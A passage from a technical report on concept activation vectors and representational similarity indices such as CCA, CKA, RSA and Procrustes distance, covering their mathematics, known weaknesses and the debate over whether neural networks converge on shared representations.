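# Concept activation vectors as a tool for comparing feature spaces across neural networks

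## Feature spaces and why they are hard to compare

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a property people can name, such as "striped", "head" or "deceptive". Researchers compute the vector from two sets of examples, one with the property and one without it. Most use it to study a single network, but they can also use it to compare two. If both networks have a direction for "head", researchers can check whether the two directions pick out the same images, or whether "head" is as close to "torso" in one network as in the other. Comparing named properties avoids having to match the raw numbers inside the two networks, which do not correspond to each other even when the networks have the same design, training data and accuracy.

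### Layers, activations and feature spaces

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each resulting number belongs to one unit, or neuron, of the layer, and the whole list of them for one input is the layer's *activation* for that input. If a layer has D units, each input becomes a point in a D-dimensional space, called the layer's *feature space* or latent space. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the activations for N inputs as a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit.

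In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the units form a stack of grids. Each grid, called a *channel*, holds the responses of one small filter that the layer slides over the whole image. An activation therefore has three dimensions, channels by height by width. Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for *Convergent Learning* (2015). The network's first convolutional layer has 96 channels of 55 by 55 positions, or 290,400 numbers per image. The fifth has 256 channels of 13 by 13, or 43,264 numbers. Averaging each channel over its positions reduces the fifth layer's activation to 256 numbers, which show how strongly each filter responded but not where.

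Most language models use another design, the transformer, and researchers usually take their activations from the *residual stream*. This is a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

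A *concept* is a property of an input that people can name. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) gives "head" and "green" as examples for images. People define concepts in terms of inputs, so two networks can share a concept without sharing any units.

### No shared coordinates

The simplest obstacle to comparing activations number by number is that layers can differ in width. A layer with 256 channels has nothing to match the 257th channel of a layer with 384, and the comparison would not be much easier if the widths were equal.

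Swapping two hidden units along with their output weights can change a network's activations without changing its output. For example, a network's last hidden layer might have two units, the first responding to stripes and the second to green. A photo of a zebra gives the activation (4, 1), and the output is twice the first number minus three times the second, or 2·4 − 3·1 = 5. After the swap, the zebra's activation is (1, 4), and the output is still −3·1 + 2·4 = 5. The activation for a photo of a frog changes from (1, 4) to (4, 1), and the output stays at −10.

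*Cosine similarity*, the usual measure of agreement between two directions, shows how much damage this does. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Between the zebra's activations in the two networks it is (4·1 + 1·4)/17 = 0.47, although the networks differ only in the numbering of their units. The direction for "striped" fares worse. It is (1, 0) in the original network and (0, 1) in the swapped one, with a cosine of 0. Anyone who copied (1, 0) across as a detector of stripes would have a detector of green.

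The swap works in any layer that applies its nonlinear function σ to each unit separately. Write the layer as σ(Wx + b) and the weights of the next layer as V. For a permutation matrix P, which only reorders a list, replace W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ. The reordering passes through σ untouched, PᵀP cancels, and the result is the old function:

$$VP^{\top}\sigma(PWx + Pb) = VP^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx + b) = V\sigma(Wx + b).$$

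In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted the ways to reorder a network's units without changing its output. There are about 10^3498 for a plain three-layer network with 512 units per layer and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. A training run can end up with any of these equivalent versions, depending on the random seed.

Networks trained from different starting points differ in more than the order of their units, so sorting one network's units to match the other's is not enough to make them comparable. Li and colleagues trained four AlexNets from different random starting points and got nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose responses to the same images correlated best with it. Some units had almost perfect counterparts, with correlations near 1, but for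 the worst-matched units the best correlation was about 0.3. Units matched best in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because two networks can span the same subspace with different sets of units: one might use six filters for faces and the other five, which leaves one filter without a partner. However, the subspaces also match only partly. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared groups of units in networks trained from different starting points and found that the same convolutional layers were less similar than people generally expected.

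A transformer's residual stream can be represented in even more equivalent ways, because its axes can be rotated as well as reordered. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one can rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate without changing the model's behaviour. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, gives the conditions under which this is exact for transformers that use a normalisation step called RMSNorm. The same rotation must be applied to the token embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix. In practice, the axes are not completely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates have special significance in trained models, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately.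 However, these special axes help in comparing two models only if they are the same in both.

Different training runs of the same model do not seem to represent concepts along the same directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, by computing the rotation that best maps one run's activations onto another's. The average distance of these rotations from the identity (no rotation) was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation is about √(2·512) = 32.00. McCann also computed directions for three concepts, including positive sentiment, in one run and added them unchanged to the activations of the others. They shifted the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as far as those of the original run, so a concept vector used in the wrong run can disrupt its outputs. This is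 one researcher's work on small models, and rotation does not explain all of the difference between runs, since the responses of individual learned features still correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.44 after the best rotation. Neither limitation changes the practical result that a direction from one run is close to a random direction when used unchanged in another.

The arrangement of the points does roughly carry over from run to run. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained the same small network to compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers and reconstruct them. Each run placed the images differently in the plane, but the distances between them were nearly the same every time. They also compared two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared words.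 The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its cosines with the same 300 reference words in both sets, the average rose to 0.86. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare this to two maps of one city, which can place a landmark at different points on the page and still show the same way from one landmark to the next.

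### Three things "similar" can mean

Two neural networks can be similar in different ways. They can give the same answers to the same inputs. They can arrange inputs similarly, placing the same ones near each other and the same ones far apart. They can also share concepts: both might have a direction for "striped", for example, that responds to the same things. Networks that are similar in one of these ways can differ in another.

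We can add a third unit to the earlier network, which has one unit for stripes and one for green. The new unit responds to brightness and has an output weight of zero, so the network's outputs do not change. But if the photos of the zebra and the frog are both bright, their activations are now (4, 1, 10) and (1, 4, 10), and the cosine between them rises from 0.47 to 0.92. The activations are therefore arranged quite differently in the two networks, even though the outputs are identical and "striped" is exactly as easy to read from the new network as from the old one.

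Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out this effect in general for networks with one hidden layer. They trained two-unit networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and then added redundant units. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had already proved a matching result for two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can give the hidden activations almost any shape. In one demonstration the hidden points trace the outline of an elephant. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden activations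 can give different outputs if they have different W₂.

Both papers prove that this can happen, and also give conditions under which it cannot. Braun and colleagues show that, among all the linear networks that solve a task, those with the smallest weights arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and reflection. They also show that networks that must withstand noise in their weights have little freedom in how they arrange the inputs. Theiss and colleagues find conditions under which choosing the smallest weights has a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Neither result establishes how close a large network comes to this after ordinary training, so for now it is safer to treat outputs and arrangement as separate. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains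 the difference. The converse does not hold, since networks with different activations can still give the same outputs. Two networks may also agree on outputs only because the test inputs are easy, and disagree on unusual ones.

Two networks can arrange inputs very similarly even when only one of them has a usable direction for a particular property. This can happen when the property is rare or faint, because it then contributes little to the distances between inputs. Similarity indices such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which reduce the comparison of two arrangements to one score, can easily miss this difference.

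Which question matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer choosing between two equally accurate pedestrian detectors may want the one that represents heads and legs more clearly. Mikriukov and colleagues have such safety-critical uses in mind, and they list model selection and the discovery of dataset bias as possible applications, though they test neither. If the direction for "cow" is similar to the direction for "grass" in a network trained on one photo collection but not in a network trained on another, the first collection is worth checking for bias. A developer may also want to know what an update changed inside a model whose test scores stayed the same.

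Reusing a safety probe is the most demanding case. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept such as "deceptive" from a model's activations, and a team that has built one would like to use it on the next model too. Moschella and colleagues note that components trained on one feature space do not fit another. This can be a problem even between versions of the same model. McCann measured a rotation between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of a single Pythia run that was about half as far from "no rotation" as the one between separate runs. Those steps span nearly all of training, and a short update probably moves the axes much less. McCann also compared two checkpoints from the later part of a toy transformer's training. Features learned at the earlier checkpoint accounted for 90 to 95 percent of the variance at the later one, with no correction.

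### Measures that run over shared inputs

Two networks have no units in common, but they can process the same images. If each network scores every test image for "striped", the two lists of scores can be compared image by image, even if the layers have different widths and their axes don't correspond.

*Pearson correlation* measures how close the relation between two lists of scores is to a straight line. It is the cosine between the lists after subtracting each list's mean, so it doesn't depend on the scale or starting level of the scores. If three images score (1, 2, 3) in one network and (10, 20, 60) in the other, the Pearson correlation is 0.94. *Spearman correlation* is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank. The three images have the same order in both networks, so their Spearman correlation is exactly 1. Mikriukov and colleagues use Pearson for their comparisons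 and say Spearman is also valid. The choice matters when one network's scores bunch up at one end, because a single extreme image can dominate a Pearson correlation.

Concepts can also be compared using pixels instead of whole images. Some methods produce a mask for each concept, marking the part of a picture where the network responds to that concept. Two masks at the size of the original picture can be compared by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If one mask for "head" covers 6 pixels, the other covers 4, and they share 3, the IoU is 3/(6 + 4 − 3) ≈ 0.43. IoU ranges from 0 for masks that do not overlap to 1 for identical masks.

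The last measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), checks a concept vector against labels instead of against another network. It is the chance that a randomly chosen example of the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen non-example, with ties counting half. Suppose two striped images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two plain ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The striped image scores higher in three of the four striped-plain pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A useless vector would get about 0.5. Two networks can both reach a high AUROC for "striped" and still rank the striped images differently among themselves, which a correlation between their scores would reveal.

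## Similarity indices: comparing networks without concepts

Most researchers who compare networks do so without concepts. They run the same N inputs through both networks and use a *similarity index* to reduce the two tables of activations, X and Y, to one number. Each row of X corresponds to the row of Y for the same input, but the columns don't have to correspond, so most indices also work for layers of different widths.

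Every index treats some differences between X and Y as meaningless. Reordering the units should not affect the score. Researchers disagree about whether rotating the feature space or stretching it along one axis should, and this disagreement explains much of the difference between the indices. Unless noted otherwise, the formulas below assume that each column has had its mean subtracted, so adding the same vector to every activation (a *translation*) does not affect the score either.

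### Canonical correlation

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other whose values over the inputs correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,w'} \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\; Yw').$$

CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until no directions remain in the narrower layer. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. Since the search covers every possible weighted sum, the score does not change when a layer's activations are translated or transformed by any invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch.

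Klabunde and colleagues describe two variants in their survey. Raghu and colleagues proposed singular value CCA (SVCCA) in 2017 because they considered part of each activation to be noise. They keep only each layer's *principal components*, the directions in which its activations vary most, up to 99 percent of the variance, and run CCA on those. Rotation, uniform rescaling and translation leave SVCCA unchanged, but stretching an axis can change which directions survive the cut. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

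$$\text{PWCCA} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j \left| \langle Xw_i,\, x_j \rangle \right|,$$

where x_j is the column for unit j and the weights add up to 1. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the first layer's raw activations. Uniform rescaling and translation leave the score unchanged. Rotation does not, because it changes the sums of absolute values. Swapping X and Y can also change the score, since the weights come only from X.

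In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that an index cannot be informative about wide layers if it is unchanged by every invertible linear map. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, some invertible matrix turns this set of vectors into any other such set of the same size. For example, with two photos and two units, an invertible matrix can map (4, 1) and (1, 4) onto any two vectors that do not lie on the same line through the origin. An index unchanged by such maps therefore gives all these sets the same score. CCA then gives perfect correlations between any two networks, trained or not. Avoiding this problem in AlexNet's first convolutional layer would take more than 290,400 images. Some networks have layers with more units than there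 are examples in their training set.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that how much a network's activations vary along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to stretching. CCA, however, can give the same score to a pair of networks that agree only in their largest components and to a pair that agree only in their smallest.

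### Comparing tables of similarities

The next two indices compute how similar each input is to every other input within each network, then compare the two tables of similarities, so they don't need to match units. In a small example, network A has one unit for stripes and one for green, and network B has only a unit for stripes.

| Photo | Network A (stripes, green) | Network B (stripes) |
|---|---|---|
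| Zebra | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Frog | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Watermelon | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Snowman | (0, 0) | 0 |

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. RSA lists the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs in each network, six pairs for four photos, and correlates the two networks' lists. With straight-line distances and Spearman correlation, RSA gives 0.5 for networks A and B. Rotating, uniformly rescaling or translating a network's activations does not change a score computed this way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues instead measured the similarity of two inputs by the Pearson correlation across units, which a rotation can change.

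*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products as the similarities, at least in its common linear form. After subtracting the column means, the activations in network A are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in network B are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The two tables of dot products are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0 & 0 \\ -2 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 & -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

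CKA is the cosine between these tables, with each read as one long list. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 16. The squared entries add up to 32 in K and 16 in L, so CKA is 16/√(32·16) ≈ 0.71. An equivalent formula works directly with the activations:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the same two networks CCA gives a perfect 1, because network A contains network B's only direction.

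Rotation, uniform rescaling and translation leave linear CKA unchanged, but stretching does not. If the stripes unit in network A responded three times as strongly, CKA between the old and new versions of A would be 0.78, while CCA would still be 1. Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference by writing both indices in terms of principal components. Let u_i be the pattern of the i-th component over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λ_i its share of the variation. Then

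$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda'_j \langle u_i, u'_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j {\lambda'_j}^2}}.$$

The squared version of CCA averages the same overlaps without the λ weights, so a tiny component counts as much as a huge one.

### Distances after rotation, and shared neighbours

*Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one set of activations to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over:

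$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F .$$

If the layers differ in width, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. The distance between networks A and B is 2, the length of the missing green column (−1, 1, 1, −1). Rotation and reflection don't change the distance. Many researchers first subtract the means and scale both tables to the same total size, so that translation and uniform rescaling don't change it either.

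*Mutual nearest neighbours* drops distances altogether. For each input i, one finds the k inputs closest to it in each network, and the score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}_k^{X}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{Y}(i) \rvert}{k}.$$

If three of a photo's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that photo contributes 0.3. Researchers usually find neighbours by cosine similarity, in which case rotation and uniform rescaling do not change the score. Translation can change it, because this index does not subtract the means. Any other distortion leaves the score unchanged as long as every input keeps the same neighbours.

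### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the indices on networks where it is fairly safe to assume that layers at the same depth should match. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. With linear CKA, it was 99.3 percent of the time. CCA gave the right layer 1.4 percent of the time with plain correlations and 10.6 percent with squared ones. The figures for SVCCA were 9.9 and 15.1 percent, respectively, and PWCCA was right 11.1 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

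This result did much to make CKA the standard choice, but the gap was specific to that kind of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, all the indices did reasonably well, and squared CCA was slightly ahead of most. The test also only requires an index to rank the right layer above the others. An index can do this perfectly even if its values mean little on their own, so we can't use the test to judge whether a CKA of 0.7 is high.

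### When the scores mislead

A single unusual input can produce almost any CKA score. For example, if network B has only a stripes unit and network C has only a green unit, their CKA over the four photos is 0. Adding a fifth photo that drives both units to 20 raises CKA to 0.97, although nothing has changed on the other four. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) investigated such weaknesses. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises that work as showing that CKA is sensitive to shifts in the activations of a subset of inputs, and that targeted changes can raise or lower the score at will.

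These shifts can leave the network's behaviour unchanged, since they can run along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, as with the brightness unit in the earlier example. Davari and colleagues found that they could often change CKA easily without substantially changing a model's behaviour.

CKA can also miss differences in small directions when large ones dominate. When network A's stripes unit is tripled, its CKA with network B is 0.99, even though B does not represent green. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that CKA depends on the square of a principal component's variance. Normalized Bures similarity, which is closely related to Procrustes distance, depends on the unsquared variance, so it is less prone to this problem.

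A low score can also be misleading, because networks that represent the same concepts can have a low CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that are aligned in a weak sense but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches 0 as M grows. The stripes and green example gives the same formula if one network has M identical units for stripes and one for green, and the other has one for stripes and M for green. With M = 10, CKA is 0.20, although both networks represent the same two concepts. The paper proves that a version of CKA that first removes differences in scale and redundant copies gives 1 when the weak alignment is exact.

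CKA scores can also be too high when a layer has many units and the researcher has few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* describes how ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated tables as the number of units per input grows. A debiased version fixes this and can go below zero. Enough data also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, but one that emphasises small distances needed 30,000. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) got different values from several versions of CKA on the same ten pairs of synthetic datasets, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

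*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison of indices, tests 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks. It has six tests, each using networks whose relative similarity can be predicted. In one, some networks learn from correct labels and others from random ones, and a good measure should rate networks with the same training as more similar to each other than to the rest. In another, networks whose predictions differ more should get lower similarity scores. No measure did consistently well. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision was a little-used one based on shared neighbours.

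The test most relevant to concepts checks whether a measure can distinguish networks that rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data that revealed the correct label to varying degrees, so some networks learned to depend on them and others did not. For the image classifier ResNet18, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. For the language model BERT on movie reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and the best measures, all based on neighbours, reached only 0.64. CKA can therefore be the best measure for language overall and still do poorly at distinguishing language models that use different features.

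### Do networks converge?

The choice of index is central to a dispute about whether networks are becoming more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, objectives, and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. They also argue that larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one.

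"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models using mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. Models that solved more of 19 test tasks were more similar to one another. The paper then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The two models agree when the images nearest to an image in the vision model are the ones whose captions are nearest to its caption in the language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores only reached about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Two unrelated models would get about 0.01.

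Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because CKA also counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. This argument is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from networks sharing a whole arrangement to networks placing the same things close together.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent trend comes from model size. Larger models have wider layers, and the CKA that unrelated layers get by chance grows roughly with the ratio of units to inputs. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers commonly report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 24-layer models have 576, so the highest chance score tends to be higher for the deeper models.

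Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and recompute the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This shows what chance alone produces. If τ is the level that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with τ = 0.25 becomes 0.20, and any score at or below 0.25 becomes 0. Gröger and colleagues applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation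 Hypothesis. Their phrase "largely disappears" is a little strong, because the correlations for the global indices are still well above zero.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the neighbour results. With only 1,024 images to choose from, a car's ten nearest neighbours may just be the ten other vehicles, so two models can have the same neighbours even if they represent finer details differently. When Koepke and colleagues increased the pool to 15 million images, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger pools, so pool size alone doesn't explain the drop.

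Agreement between vision and language remained stable when k grew with the pool, staying at 1 percent of it. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so Koepke and colleagues regard the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found as agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models against the original trend. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with vision levelled off instead of continuing to rise, although the trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain language modelling.

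In their comparison on ImageNet photos, the measured similarity between vision and language models depended strongly on the index. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was 83 to 92 percent of that between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured with RSA. Three principal components carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA, and these were the ones the models shared. Longer captions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap between vision and language models.

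Work from the second half of 2026 has mostly tried to separate questions that these studies mix together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local indices in the earlier comparison differ both in how far apart the inputs are and in whether they compare the distances themselves or only their order. It finds that the order converges at both scales, with a weaker trend when the distances must match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that reach conflicting conclusions about the same models because they use different criteria. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that a language model can score higher just because its activations depend less on a caption's wording. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the original trend continues for newer language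 models if the captions are informative enough, but that agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement within either group.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a theorem about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the paired views in each relate the same states of that world, the networks' solutions are the same up to a rotation. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word, which does not meet this condition, and the paper offers this as a reason why they match vision models only partly. The paper's text encoder, with 109 million parameters, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. Shang and colleagues instead compare the directions from one input to another, which they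 find are similar across 44 encoders.

The evidence supports convergence on broad categories better than convergence on a single representation. The second claim matters less for the rest of this report, which mostly compares vision models with each other or language models with each other. Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of about 0.82 even between vision models from different families. But a high score does not establish that two models share any particular concept.

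### What one number leaves out

Network A has units for stripes and green, B has only stripes, and C has only green. The CKA score with A is 0.71 for both B and C, even though B lacks green and C lacks stripes. An engineer who needed a network that recognises stripes could not use this score to choose between B and C.

Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Kornblith and colleagues compared the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found that the part the networks shared had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two networks can therefore get a high score because both separate cats from trucks, even if they represent fur, wheels or other properties that vary within a class differently. The indices use no labels for such properties, so they cannot show which ones the networks represent similarly. Testing whether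 both networks represent fur requires examples with and without it.

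## How a concept activation vector is built

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "concept activation vector" and the standard method for turning examples with and without a concept into a direction. The method does not change the network, and the concept need not be one of the classes the network learned to recognise.

### From examples to a direction

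The researcher first chooses a layer l, whose activation for an input x is written f_l(x). The choice matters because a concept may be easier to read in some layers than in others. Kim and colleagues could read colours accurately throughout an image classifier, but objects and people were easier to read in the higher layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) also argues that vectors for one concept in two layers of the same network are not interchangeable, because adding each vector to its own layer's activation generally has a different effect. The paper recommends computing vectors in several layers.

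The next step is to collect probe data. For "striped", this means a set P of photos of striped things and a set N of other photos, usually random ones. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The photos in N can also show competing concepts, such as dots and mesh, which produces a *relative* CAV that represents what distinguishes stripes from them.

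The researcher runs all the photos through the network, records their activations at layer l, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consists of a weight vector w and a number b, chosen so that as far as possible

$$w \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0 \ \text{ for } x \in P, \qquad w \cdot f_l(x) + b < 0 \ \text{ for } x \in N.$$

One common choice is logistic regression, which minimises

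$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(w \cdot f_l(x) + b)}\right) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,w \cdot f_l(x) + b}\right).$$

Each term is close to zero when a photo is far on the correct side of the boundary and large when the photo is far on the wrong side. Another common choice is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets.

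The boundary consists of all points a with w·a + b = 0. For any two points a and a′ on it, subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. It points towards the side with the concept. Dividing it by its length gives the CAV:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The dot product v·f_l(x) then scores any new photo for the concept. In the same way, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes.

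Only the direction of w is meaningful, because its length can grow without limit. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed vectors for 148 concepts in ResNet50, using 50 photos with each concept and 50 without. The layer had far more units than there were photos, and logistic regression separated the training photos perfectly for every concept. When this happens, making w longer always reduces the loss. Ordinary gradient descent still approaches a fixed direction, the one with the widest gap between the two sets of photos. *Probing the Probes* reports that the Adam algorithm reaches significantly different solutions, so two researchers with the same photos and network can get different vectors.

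Perfect accuracy on the training photos also reveals little about the vector, so researchers test it on new photos. Nicolson and colleagues put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 percent. Even good accuracy on new photos does not prove that the vector represents the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected photos that a concept's classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other photos without the concept. The second classifier was trained without any examples of the concept, but it still detected it with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the original. Much of the original's accuracy probably came from things that often appear alongside the concept, such as roads in photos of cars.

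### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues built these vectors to test whether a concept influences a network's output. Let h_k be the network's output for class k, such as "zebra", as a function of the activation at layer l. Its sensitivity to the concept for input x is the rate at which h_k changes as the activation moves along v:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

The *TCAV score* (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of class-k inputs for which this is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.9. Any two sets of photos produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the CAV with many different random sets N, typically 500, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues describe the test as comparing the scores with those of random vectors.

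The TCAV score measures whether the output depends on a concept, but a network can represent a concept without using it. The earlier three-unit network has units for stripes, green and brightness, with output weights of 2, −3 and 0. Its sensitivity is 2 for "striped" and 0 for "bright", although brightness is just as easy to read from the activations. Two networks can also have the same TCAV score for stripes in zebras and still differ in which photos they represent as striped. The score alone therefore doesn't measure how similar two feature spaces are, although the concept activation vectors used to compute it can be used to build such a measure.

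### Difference of means and pattern vectors

A simpler method needs no classifier. It averages the activations of the concept examples, averages those of the other examples, and subtracts:

$$v_{\text{diff}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \mu^{+} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_l(x), \quad \mu^{-} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_l(x).$$

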